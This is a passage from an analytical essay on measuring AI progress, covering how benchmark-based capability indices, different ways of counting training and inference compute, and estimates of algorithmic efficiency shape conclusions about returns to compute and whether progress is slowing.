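Epoch AI had treated the two measures as agreeing because growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40% in October 2024. If Lewis is right, both measures may share the same flaw. His account also fits WeirdML V2, the only measure that showed no acceleration in Epoch AI's later study. WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark with a fairly gentle slope, so it had no switch from old tests to new ones.

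Lewis admits that the case is far from conclusive. The benchmarks may have become sharper while the ECI formula correctly adjusted for the change. Most results also come from recent models, and very easy or very hard benchmarks may look less sharp only because those models score near the top or bottom of them. Recalculating the index with only older or only newer benchmarks would be a natural test, but Lewis decided against it because the data are already so sparse that noise might hide a real acceleration.

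Before Lewis wrote his essay, Epoch AI had checked for a different possible artefact, that more frequent releases could look like faster progress. It prepared each dataset in four ways, one of which filled in the days between releases with a smooth line, and its main conclusions held. But all four versions used the same benchmarks, so any distortion in the benchmarks would affect them all. According to Lewis, Epoch AI maintains in its FAQ that the index is linear in capability, or at least in how impressive a model is. But a commenter on *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* claimed that "basically everyone who works on the metrics" agrees with Lewis.

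The ECI's growth rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. In the worst case, where the whole 1.5-fold difference in slope carried over into the index, the true rate after 2024 would be about 10 points a year. Most of the acceleration would then disappear, or all of it with the twofold figure. The actual effect is probably much smaller, because the formula corrects for at least some of the difference. Still, it is less certain that the frontier slope rose after 2024 than it would appear from the growth rates alone.

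### Claims that need only rank order

Many claims about progress don't require a scale with equal steps, because they remain true however the scale is stretched, as long as the models stay in the same order. Examples are that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4, that the largest model in a family usually beats the smallest, and that a particular model was the first to solve a particular problem. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, Lewis agreed that the correlation between the ECI and time horizons is partial evidence that "more capable" has a general sense.

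Even the ranking of two closely matched models can be unclear. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes one system that solves about 40% of ordinary FrontierMath problems and 20% of the hardest ones, and another that solves 60% and 5%. Which system is better at mathematics depends on how much weight the hardest problems deserve. Two versions of Google's Gemini 3 seemed to show roughly this pattern.

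Ranking a single series of models from worst to best cannot show whether gains are shrinking. If B is better than A and C is better than B, rescaling the scores can make either gap the larger one without changing the order.

Comparing two methods over the same range of performance doesn't depend on the choice of capability measure. Suppose one training recipe needs ten times the compute to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-4.5's, and another needs a hundred times. The second recipe scales worse over that range on any measure, because both start and finish at the same points. Ord's comparison of RL with inference on the AIME is of this kind, so it doesn't depend on how much capability a percentage point represents. Estimates of how much compute a new method saves in matching last year's models don't depend on the measure either, since they compare the compute needed to reach the same performance.

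None of these comparisons can measure the gain from the next tenfold increase in compute, because it will take models to levels that no earlier model has reached. For such questions, Lewis recommends looking at specific outcomes. Someone worried about AI and cybersecurity could track the number of incidents or the price of insurance. Money is at least a clear unit, and what customers will pay for an upgraded model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, although a small improvement in ability can be worth far more than a large one.

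## Which compute to count

Even if analysts agree on how to measure capability, they must decide which compute to plot it against. This choice hardly mattered until 2024. Epoch AI estimates that most language models before then used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in all later training, so leaving out the later stages lowered the total by only about 1%.

Reasoning models have given developers more ways to raise a model's scores with compute. They can now do more pre-training or more RL, train on text written by a stronger model, run more experiments in search of a better recipe, or let the model reason longer during the test. A model's position on the graph depends on which of these uses of compute the analyst counts.

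### Pre-training and RL

Pre-training compute alone is the right measure for judging whether predicting more text with larger models still improves capabilities. The original scaling laws use it, but it works badly for reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share the same pre-training, so a graph of capability against pre-training compute would place one directly above the other, and the gain per tenfold increase between them would be infinite.

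Adding RL compute to pre-training compute gives the total for the final training run, which most published estimates are meant to measure. This total is relevant to a developer who wants to know what a bigger final run would bring. But it counts a FLOP of RL the same as a FLOP of pre-training, and the gain from a larger total depends on how the developer divides it between the two.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, looked for the best division of compute between pre-training and RL. Testing many divisions on frontier models would be far too expensive, so they trained small models, with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters, to play chess. The models learned to predict moves in human games, then trained on examples of written-out analysis, and finally did RL on chess puzzles, earning a reward only if every move was correct.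 For four model sizes, the researchers started RL from copies saved at different points in pre-training and compared the results at equal total compute.

With a small compute budget, it was best to use nearly all of it for pre-training, because RL achieved little when it started from a weak model. As the budget grew, extra pre-training helped less and the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters.

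Shen and colleagues then fitted a formula to these runs:

**puzzle score = f(pre-training loss) + g × log₁₀(RL compute ÷ reference compute)**

The first term is the score the model would reach at a reference amount of RL compute, and it is higher when pre-training loss is lower. The second adds g points for every tenfold increase in RL compute, and g is larger for models that pre-trained on more data. Using the formula to compare 400 ways of dividing each of 260 compute budgets gives a best RL share that rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. These percentages are predictions from the fitted formula, since nobody trained a model at every division.

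The study is weak evidence about frontier models. Its largest hypothetical budget was 10²¹ FLOP, and GPT-4's training used about 20,000 times as much. Chess puzzles also have a single correct answer that a computer can check, unlike much of what people ask of language models. Shen and colleagues did repeat part of the work with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. Lower pre-training loss again predicted better results after RL, but they did not test how best to divide compute between pre-training and RL.

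Even in chess, the best split of compute between pre-training and RL depends on how the model is scored. The percentages above are for solving a puzzle on the first try. When a model got 16 tries, RL barely helped the larger models, and more pre-training was often the better use of compute. The finding that RL's best share grows with the budget is more likely to hold for frontier models than the figures of 20% and 28%.

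A gradual change of this size would hardly alter the graph anyway. Total training compute is 1.25 times pre-training compute when RL's share is 20%, and 1.39 times when it is 28%, a difference of about 0.05 orders of magnitude. Even an equal split, which is how Ord read xAI's chart for Grok 4, would put the total only 0.3 orders of magnitude above pre-training alone.

The method of counting RL compute also matters. Shen and colleagues count ten operations per parameter for each token in RL, compared with six in pre-training. Generating the token takes two, running it through a reference copy of the model takes two, and training on it takes six. Applying the usual factor of six to this kind of RL would miss 40% of its compute.

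### GPT-5's place on the graph

A developer can shift a point much further by changing its whole approach between two models. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the hundredfold steps between earlier whole-numbered GPTs, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's central estimate of GPT-5's training compute is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifteenth of that.

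Epoch AI also thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has published neither figure. The evidence for GPT-4.5 is fairly direct. Based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is two to nine times the 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI inferred from the model's scores, and it would put GPT-4.5 well above the central estimate for GPT-5.

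The case for a smaller GPT-5 is less direct. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning techniques allowed developers to cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, developers could match a model that once took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. The estimate comes from limited data, and the factor varies between benchmarks.

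Epoch AI says competition left OpenAI no time to apply the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. This explanation of OpenAI's reasons is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much compute GPT-5 used. The upper end of the published range for GPT-5, which reaches 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, overlaps with the range for GPT-4.5.

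Including GPT-5 can therefore make the gains from compute look very large. On the central estimate, GPT-5 gained about 50 ECI points over GPT-4 per tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 9 for the LLaMA families. But GPT-5 scored about 13 points higher than GPT-4.5, probably with less compute, so a line through those two models would imply that adding compute lowers scores.

Both lines are misleading because OpenAI had changed what it spent compute on. In Epoch AI's illustration, the model matches its predecessor for about a ninth of the cost because it uses a better kind of post-training. The final run doesn't include the compute used to find and test such methods. GPT-5 would be to the left of GPT-4.5 on a graph of final runs, but probably to its right on a graph of total development compute, because OpenAI's R&D spending was growing.

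Other companies' models show a similar pattern. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs would have grown more than fiftyfold over the same period. The biggest runs often didn't produce the best models. Many of the best models from those years therefore fall within about half an order of magnitude of each other in final training compute, so a threefold error in one estimate is as large as the spread of the whole group.

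Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months, a pace they could not sustain for long once post-training made up a large share of the total. The prediction seems to have been right. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run, at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer reported that the 100,000 chips Jensen Huang mentioned were part of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, so the length of the run is now the main missing number needed to estimate its compute.

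OpenAI hasn't said how it divided that compute. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits pre-training, RL and alignment (work on making the model behave as intended) together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said a lot of the compute went into safety and alignment. If he meant training compute, some of it may have done little for benchmark scores, in which case using even an accurate total would understate the gain from the rest.

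### Teachers and synthetic data

OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training. Developers also use large models to write text or worked solutions for smaller ones to learn from. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the compute used to train the larger one.

The teacher model's training compute should count if the question is how much compute it takes to reach a given level of ability from scratch. Without it, a small model can look remarkably efficient because much of its ability came from an earlier training run. The teacher may belong to another company. Anthropic says the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, and an estimate based on MiniMax's own chips would leave out the compute used to produce Claude.

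Few developers say whether they used a teacher. One exception concerns Claude 3.5 Sonnet: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training, according to Epoch AI. Even with this information, a teacher's compute is awkward to count. If one teacher generates data for ten models, adding its full training compute to each model's total counts the same compute ten times. It is easier to add only the compute used to generate the data and report the teacher's training compute separately.

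### Research and experiments

Companies also use a great deal of compute on experiments and on models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute spending in 2024, which totaled about $5 billion. For two Chinese companies, the share was 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai.

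The spending figures for the two Chinese companies come from their Hong Kong stock exchange listing documents. Denain and Wu estimated the final-run costs from the FLOP, the chips' speed and utilisation, and rental prices. About 40% of MiniMax's total is a rough estimate for a single video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, although that is too low because the R&D total still includes work on those models.

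The OpenAI figure depends on investor documents that included a forecast for the last quarter of 2024, and on a guess that RL for the early reasoning models used compute equal to between 1% and 30% of that used to train their base models. The exact shares could easily be wrong, but final runs would be a majority of R&D spending at any of the three companies only if the errors were very large.

These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP are probably higher because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to fix them. RL also complicates the conversion from spending to FLOP. Denain and Wu assume chips usually reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training but 20% or less in RL, so a dollar spent on RL buys fewer operations.

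Total R&D compute is the best measure for an investor who wants to know what the next advance will cost. It is a poor guide to the return from a larger training run because it includes the compute used to discover better methods. A company that copies those methods can skip much of the search, so Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to devote a larger share of their R&D compute to final training runs. This was true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai.

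A company's whole compute budget is an even broader measure. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, but that money also pays for running models for customers.

### One model in five positions

Suppose a company trains Model A with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, no RL and no teacher. It then pre-trains Model B, which has 100 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. RL on another 2 trillion tokens, at ten operations per parameter per token, adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

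All the numbers in this example are invented. Some of B's training text came from a teacher model with a trillion parameters, which generated a trillion tokens. Generating text takes two operations per parameter per token, so this adds another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the teacher took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For each model, the final run (pre-training plus RL) used a tenth of the R&D compute. B scores 20 points higher than A.

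| Compute counted | Model A (FLOP) | Model B (FLOP) | Increase | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3× | 42 |
| Pre-training and RL | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 4× | 33 |
| The same, plus writing synthetic data | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 5× | 29 |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 2 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²⁵ | 35× | 13 |
| All R&D | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 4× | 33 |

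Model B's compute differs 13-fold between the first and last rows. But counting all R&D gives the same gain per tenfold increase as counting only the final run, because the final run is a tenth of the total for both models and the ratio between their compute stays the same. Counting the teacher's compute does change the gain, because only B had a teacher.

Using different counting rules for A and B is worse than using one slightly unsuitable rule for both. If an analyst counted only the final run for A but all R&D compute for B, compute would appear to have grown 40-fold, and the gain per tenfold increase would be 12 points instead of 33.

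### Compute during the test

Counting inference compute is useful to a user who wants to know what the model can do with a given amount of computation per task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured how much inference compute affects scores.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks. These six models were released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers allowed far more tokens than most published tests do, and summarised earlier work when it became too long for a model to read at once. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit answers repeatedly. In half of the attempts, it was told after each submission whether the answer was right. The researchers also included earlier results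 from two cybersecurity tests, one covering ten models and the other five.

The gain per tenfold in this table is calculated from the average gain and the two token limits. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model's score as still rising if it was growing by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens when the model reached the cap.

| Benchmark | Typical token limit | Cap in the study | Average gain (points) | Points per tenfold tokens | Still rising at the cap |
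|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | Mostly newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | Few models |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | Mixed |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |
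| Capture-the-flag hacking tasks | n/a | 50 million | n/a | n/a | All ten |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | n/a | 100 million | n/a | n/a | Three of five |

TerminalBench scores seem to rise little with a larger token limit, but the study raised the limit by only about a third. The gain per tenfold increase in tokens is close to that on FrontierMath, though a rate calculated from such a small increase may be unreliable. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain because it comes from just 12 problems and varied widely between models.

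The rules for answering also affected the scores. An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, so a model got credit even if it couldn't tell which of its answers was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra tokens added about 15 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, and about 8 when it didn't. McFadyen and colleagues used a simple, general set-up, so a more specialised one might produce larger gains.

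Newer models generally reached higher scores with large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently. They did not always need fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while the newer ones generally continued to improve.

A low fixed token limit can hide progress. Suppose an old model scores 30% with a million tokens and 32% with 10 million, while a new one, trained with ten times the compute, scores 40% and 55%. The measured gain is 10 percentage points if both models get a million tokens and 23 if both get 10 million. If the limit stays low while models get better at using more tokens, gains may appear to shrink.

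An unreported increase in the token limit causes the opposite error. Testing the old model with a million tokens and the new one with 10 million would give a gain of 25 points, and the graph would show all of it as a return to training compute. FrontierMath's usual limit has already risen from 100,000 tokens to a million, so combining scores from before and after that change would overstate the return to training compute.

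McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing old and new models under the same rules and over the same wide range of token budgets. But the same token budget can require different amounts of compute. If the new model has five times as many active parameters as the old one, it uses about five times as much compute per token.

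## Separating compute from better methods

Even with complete compute figures, an analyst would have to work out how much of the frontier slope comes from compute and how much from better methods. Many splits fit the same graph equally well, which statisticians call an identification problem.

Ho and colleagues found that the best available capability rose by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points. If compute grew fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, all three rows below give the same 13-point annual gain.

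| Fixed-method slope (ECI points per tenfold) | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from methods | Yearly cut in compute needed for the same capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 1.5× |
| 10 | 7 | 6 | 4× |
| 5 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 80× |

The last column comes from dividing the gain from methods by the slope. In the bottom row, 9.5 ÷ 5 is 1.9 orders of magnitude, or about 80-fold. A lower slope raises this figure because it attributes more of the gain to methods and makes each point of gain equivalent to more compute.

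If developers stopped adding compute but methods kept improving at the same pace, progress would fall to 2.5 points a year in the top row but only to 9.5 in the bottom row.

Adding more leading models to the graph doesn't help much in separating compute from better methods. If compute grew by exactly the same factor every year, knowing a model's compute would be the same as knowing its release date, and no statistical method could separate their effects. Real models depart from that trend, so a regression does give an answer, but it depends heavily on how the analyst sets up the regression.

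Ho and colleagues analysed their own data in two simple ways. In one, they fitted a single line of capability against compute to every model with a compute estimate. The slope was 0.22 per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or about 12 ECI points per tenfold increase, which implies that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3.5 each year. In the other, they fitted compute and release date together and found a reduction by a factor of about 20 each year, which implies a slope near 0.12, or 7 points per tenfold increase.

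Fitting a single line attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better methods. The second set-up tries to avoid this. The 95% intervals for the yearly cut are 2.6 to 4.8 and 7 to 40, which don't overlap. Each interval covers the uncertainty within one set-up, but not the uncertainty about which set-up is right.

### One recipe, several sizes

The LLaMA families allow a better approach. In the equation from Ho and colleagues, models trained with one recipe share the same b, the term for the quality of the methods, so it cancels when one model is subtracted from another:

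**C₂ − C₁ = k · (ln F₂ − ln F₁)**

If the second model used ten times the compute and is 0.46 units more capable, then k is 0.46 ÷ 2.3, or 0.20.

Slopes differ widely between some model families, which the average quoted earlier does not show. Each efficiency figure in this table is for the whole frontier, and is the rate at which methods must have improved if the corresponding family's slope applied to every model.

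| Family | Slope (k) | ECI points per tenfold | Implied yearly cut in compute (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | About 10 | 5× (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | About 11 | 4× (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | About 7 | 20× (7–50) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | About 8 | 8× (4–20) |

The three LLaMA rows are the closest this paper comes to a direct test of whether the fixed-method slope is falling. At first sight, they suggest that it is. The slope fell by 40% between LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, and the largest LLaMA 3.1 model used about 45 times as much compute as the largest LLaMA 2 model. Shrinking returns at larger scales would produce this pattern.

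But each slope is fitted to only four models. Suppose four models are spread evenly over one and a half orders of magnitude of compute. If the benchmark scores are 0.1 units (a bit over 2 ECI points) too high for the smallest model and too low by the same amount for the largest, the fitted slope drops by about 0.05, which is more than half of the fall from 0.20 to 0.12.

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, could have caused the low slope by making the small models better than their own compute would suggest. As far as they knew, though, Meta had not distilled the smaller LLaMA 3.1 models. They couldn't explain the low slope, but they had no strong reason to exclude the family.

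Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, provides a partial repeat of the test. Its slope of 0.15 falls between those of LLaMA 3.1 and the older families. Ho and colleagues had to drop their rule against distilled models to include it, so 0.15 may be too low. The Qwen result makes the LLaMA 3.1 slope seem less likely to be a fluke, but it is weak evidence of a decline.

Newer model families may not give a cleaner test. Ho and colleagues think many recent models were trained partly on synthetic data, but couldn't tell how much. A family whose small models were trained on the outputs of its large ones doesn't really have a single training recipe.

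*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated models built on several newer families, including Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. It pooled thousands of models, rather than fitting a slope to each family, and tested whether the best score available for a given amount of compute had changed over time.

### The best score for the compute

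Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 existing results, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models that closed in March 2025. They then ran the same six tests on about 2,400 more models, including some released as late as March 2026. Many of these models are existing base models that outside developers trained further. More than 600 of the leaderboard entries are versions of Llama 3 8B.

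Each model's compute figure is the pre-training compute of its base model, so all 600 sit at the same point on the compute axis. The vertical spread between them shows how much difference later training made.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know what a competent developer could achieve with a given amount of compute, so they fitted a curve along the top of the data:

**q(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + βz)**

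Here z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, L is the height of the rise, and a and β set its position and steepness. The fit penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for falling below a model's score as for being the same distance above it, so about 2% of models score above the fitted curve.

Using the single best model at each compute level would have been simpler but less reliable. For example, one version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a reasoning test called BBH, while the next best version scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, but a result like this may come from training on the test.

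To see whether methods had improved, they split the leaderboard into four periods, the last three each lasting three months. They fitted the curve to one period and counted how many models from the next period landed above it. If methods had improved, well over 2% of those later models should have been above the curve.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the curve move? |
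|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83% | Somewhat, early on |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70% | Little |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | Yes, mainly at high compute |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Little |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 54% | Little |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 56% | Little |

On the four stable tests, the share of models above the curve stayed within two percentage points of its target. This is limited evidence because it covers only three months. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold a year, they would cut it only about 1.6-fold in that time. On a test where scores rise by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that would add about 2 points, which could easily go unnoticed.

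The newly tested models cover a longer period, but the leaderboard curves still generally stayed above the best scores, with the main exceptions on MATH Level 5. On the same assumption, a year of sixfold progress would have raised scores by about 9 points, which should have been easier to see. Open-weight developers seem to have got little more out of a given amount of pre-training on the four stable tests, but a good deal more on mathematics.

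The difference between tests fits what Zhang and colleagues found about later training. Base models already score close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, so developers can gain a lot on those two tests without more pre-training. The split between compute and methods therefore depends on the task, and a combined index like the ECI can reflect only some average of the splits.

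Comparing models by size instead of compute gives different results. Zhang and colleagues estimate that between the start and end of their data, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. But a model of fixed size can use more compute if its developer trains it on more text. The MMLU-Pro score attainable with a given amount of compute hardly changed, which suggests that longer training, rather than better methods, explains much of the rise on that benchmark.

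These results apply mainly to open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues had far less data on leading models. For those, they found a clear rise with compute on GPQA Diamond but no pattern on MATH Level 5, where Denain had found a rise of 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, with some scatter. Their curve also can't show whether gains shrink at high compute because, like Shukla's, it has a built-in ceiling.

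### How fast methods improve

To see how much compute has added, outsiders would have to subtract the gains from better methods, but estimates of how fast methods are improving differ widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, puts the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability at a factor of 3 to 60. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at a factor of 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study.

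The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, gave a high-end estimate of "catch-up" progress in December 2025. It estimated that the compute needed to match a capability an earlier model has reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

| Approach | Yearly cut in compute needed |
|---|---|
| Prediction error of language models, 2012–2023 | About 2.5× |
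| One line through all models | 3.5× (2.6–4.8) |
| Slopes from the three LLaMA families | 6× (1–50) |
| Matching models of similar capability | 10× (2–400) |
| Compute and release date fitted together | 20× (7–40) |
| MIRI's catch-up estimate | 16–60× |

The first row comes from an earlier study led by Anson Ho. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that this study found methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 2.5 times a year. The figure covers only pre-training, so it leaves out any gains from RL. It may also be too high for pre-training. Whitfill has argued that efficiency and compute rose together in the historical data, and that correcting for this could lower the total by about a factor of ten.

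The next four rows come from Ho and colleagues' later paper on combining benchmarks and all use much the same data. They differ mostly because of the choice of slope, for the reason shown in this section's first table.

Matching models of similar capability, as in the fourth row, doesn't require a slope. For each narrow band of capability, Ho and colleagues found the first model to reach it, then looked for later models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell by a median of about tenfold a year, but the figure was 400-fold for one band and twofold for others.

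MIRI used a similar approach with a different capability index. Its figures of 16 and 60 come from the same data. The 16 is the median rate across capability levels, and the 60 is a weighted average of the rates on a logarithmic scale, which gives the fastest levels more influence.

This approach is sensitive to which model reaches a level first. By Ho and colleagues' figures, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the compute, and it came out about a month later. xAI probably used a lot of compute to reach a level that OpenAI could have reached with less. Treating the difference as a month's progress in methods would imply that compute efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, per year. The approach also favours models whose compute estimates are too low, because they appear to set records for efficiency.

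Catching up is also easier than leading. Developers who are behind can train on a stronger model's output, copy published techniques, and avoid approaches that have already failed. Their models can also score higher by reasoning for longer during the tests.

The catch-up rate is the right one for a regulator who wants to know how soon smaller developers will be able to afford a dangerous capability. But it shouldn't be subtracted from progress at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to learn from. Using MIRI's rate of 60-fold a year there would imply that a tenfold increase in compute adds only about 5 ECI points, compared with about 11 if methods cut the compute needed threefold a year.

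The disagreement also affects forecasts of AI progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress without more chips or human researchers. In its simulations, progress keeps speeding up in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

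### When better methods need more compute

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that a better method gives the same benefit at every scale. If the benefit varies with scale, there may be no single correct way to divide capability gains between compute and better methods.

Two hypothetical training recipes give equal capability at 10²² FLOP, but the old one adds 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute and the new one adds 11. A developer who moves from the old recipe at 10²² FLOP to the new one at 10²⁶ gains 44 points. If the developer scales up first, compute adds 36 points and the new recipe adds 8. If the developer changes recipe first, the change adds nothing and compute adds all 44. The start and finish are the same in both cases, so the data can't show which division is right.

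*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives experimental evidence that some methods work this way. The researchers trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped, so the combined changes gave a 7.9-fold gain rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Small refinements made to the transformer since 2017 helped about equally at every scale tested.

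The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the fitted lines to the scale of 2017's models gives a saving of about 77-fold.

The saving can keep growing if the new design has a steeper scaling law. If excess loss falls as C^(−0.100) with the old design and C^(−0.125) with the new one, the compute saved grows as C^(0.2). A developer who increases compute fivefold a year will then see the saving grow by 38% a year without discovering anything new. A study that compares each year's models with the old design would count this growth as progress in methods.

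The other large improvement that depended on scale was a better balance between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models. In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind found that model size and data should grow together. The two rules give similar results at small scales but diverge at larger ones.

By extrapolating, the researchers can account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over an LSTM by 2023. The move to transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the better balance a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, most of the gain came from applying two ideas at ever larger scales.

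It also means that the rate of progress depends on the starting point. Methods seem to improve every year that compute grows when they are compared with an LSTM, but they may show very little improvement over the same years when compared with a transformer from 2017.

However, this extrapolation is long. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, about 1/14,000 as many as Llama 3.1 405B. The experiments also measured prediction error rather than benchmark scores, and they didn't include RL.

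Evidence is mixed on whether newer training methods help larger models more. The improvement that Zhang and colleagues found on MATH Level 5 was mostly among models with a lot of pre-training compute, with little sign of it among smaller ones, which would be expected if newer methods work best on strong base models. The LLaMA slopes suggest otherwise. A recipe that helps more at larger scales should make the slope steeper, but LLaMA 3.1 has the flattest slope of the three.

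The simplest direct test would take four training runs, using an old recipe and a new one, each at a small scale and a large one. If the new recipe's advantage is the same at both scales, the gains from compute and from methods can be separated. If the advantage grows with scale, part of the gain comes from using the new recipe and more compute together, and can't be assigned to either alone.

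## How many models it takes to detect a slowdown

Outsiders can't run that experiment on frontier models, so they have to compare whatever models companies release. If newer models lie along a flatter line than older ones, the gain from compute may have fallen, or random scatter may have made the line flatter. The number of models needed to tell the two apart depends on how far models typically lie from the line and how widely their compute varies.

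### The error in a slope

For a straight line through n models, the typical chance error in the slope, called its standard error, is

**standard error = σ ÷ (SD of log compute × √n)**

Here σ is the typical vertical distance between a model and the line, and SD is the standard deviation of compute in orders of magnitude.

A result from Mertens and colleagues gives a rough value for σ. After they adjusted for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as models at the 10th. These percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart on a bell curve, and a factor of 41 is 1.61 orders of magnitude, so one standard deviation is 0.63 orders of magnitude. At 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, σ is about 0.5 log-odds.

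Suppose the spread of compute is 0.5 orders of magnitude, so that about two-thirds of models are within a factor of three of the average. With 20 models, the standard error of the slope is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 × √20), or 0.22. Testing for a slowdown means fitting a line to each of two periods and subtracting the slopes. With 20 models in each period, both slopes have this error, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 0.32.

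By the usual 5% standard, a change in slope is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 0.62 here, so the estimated slope would have to fall from 0.79 to below 0.17. If the true slope had halved, a test with 20 models per period would detect the change only about a quarter of the time. If extra compute had stopped helping altogether, the test would still miss it about 30% of the time.

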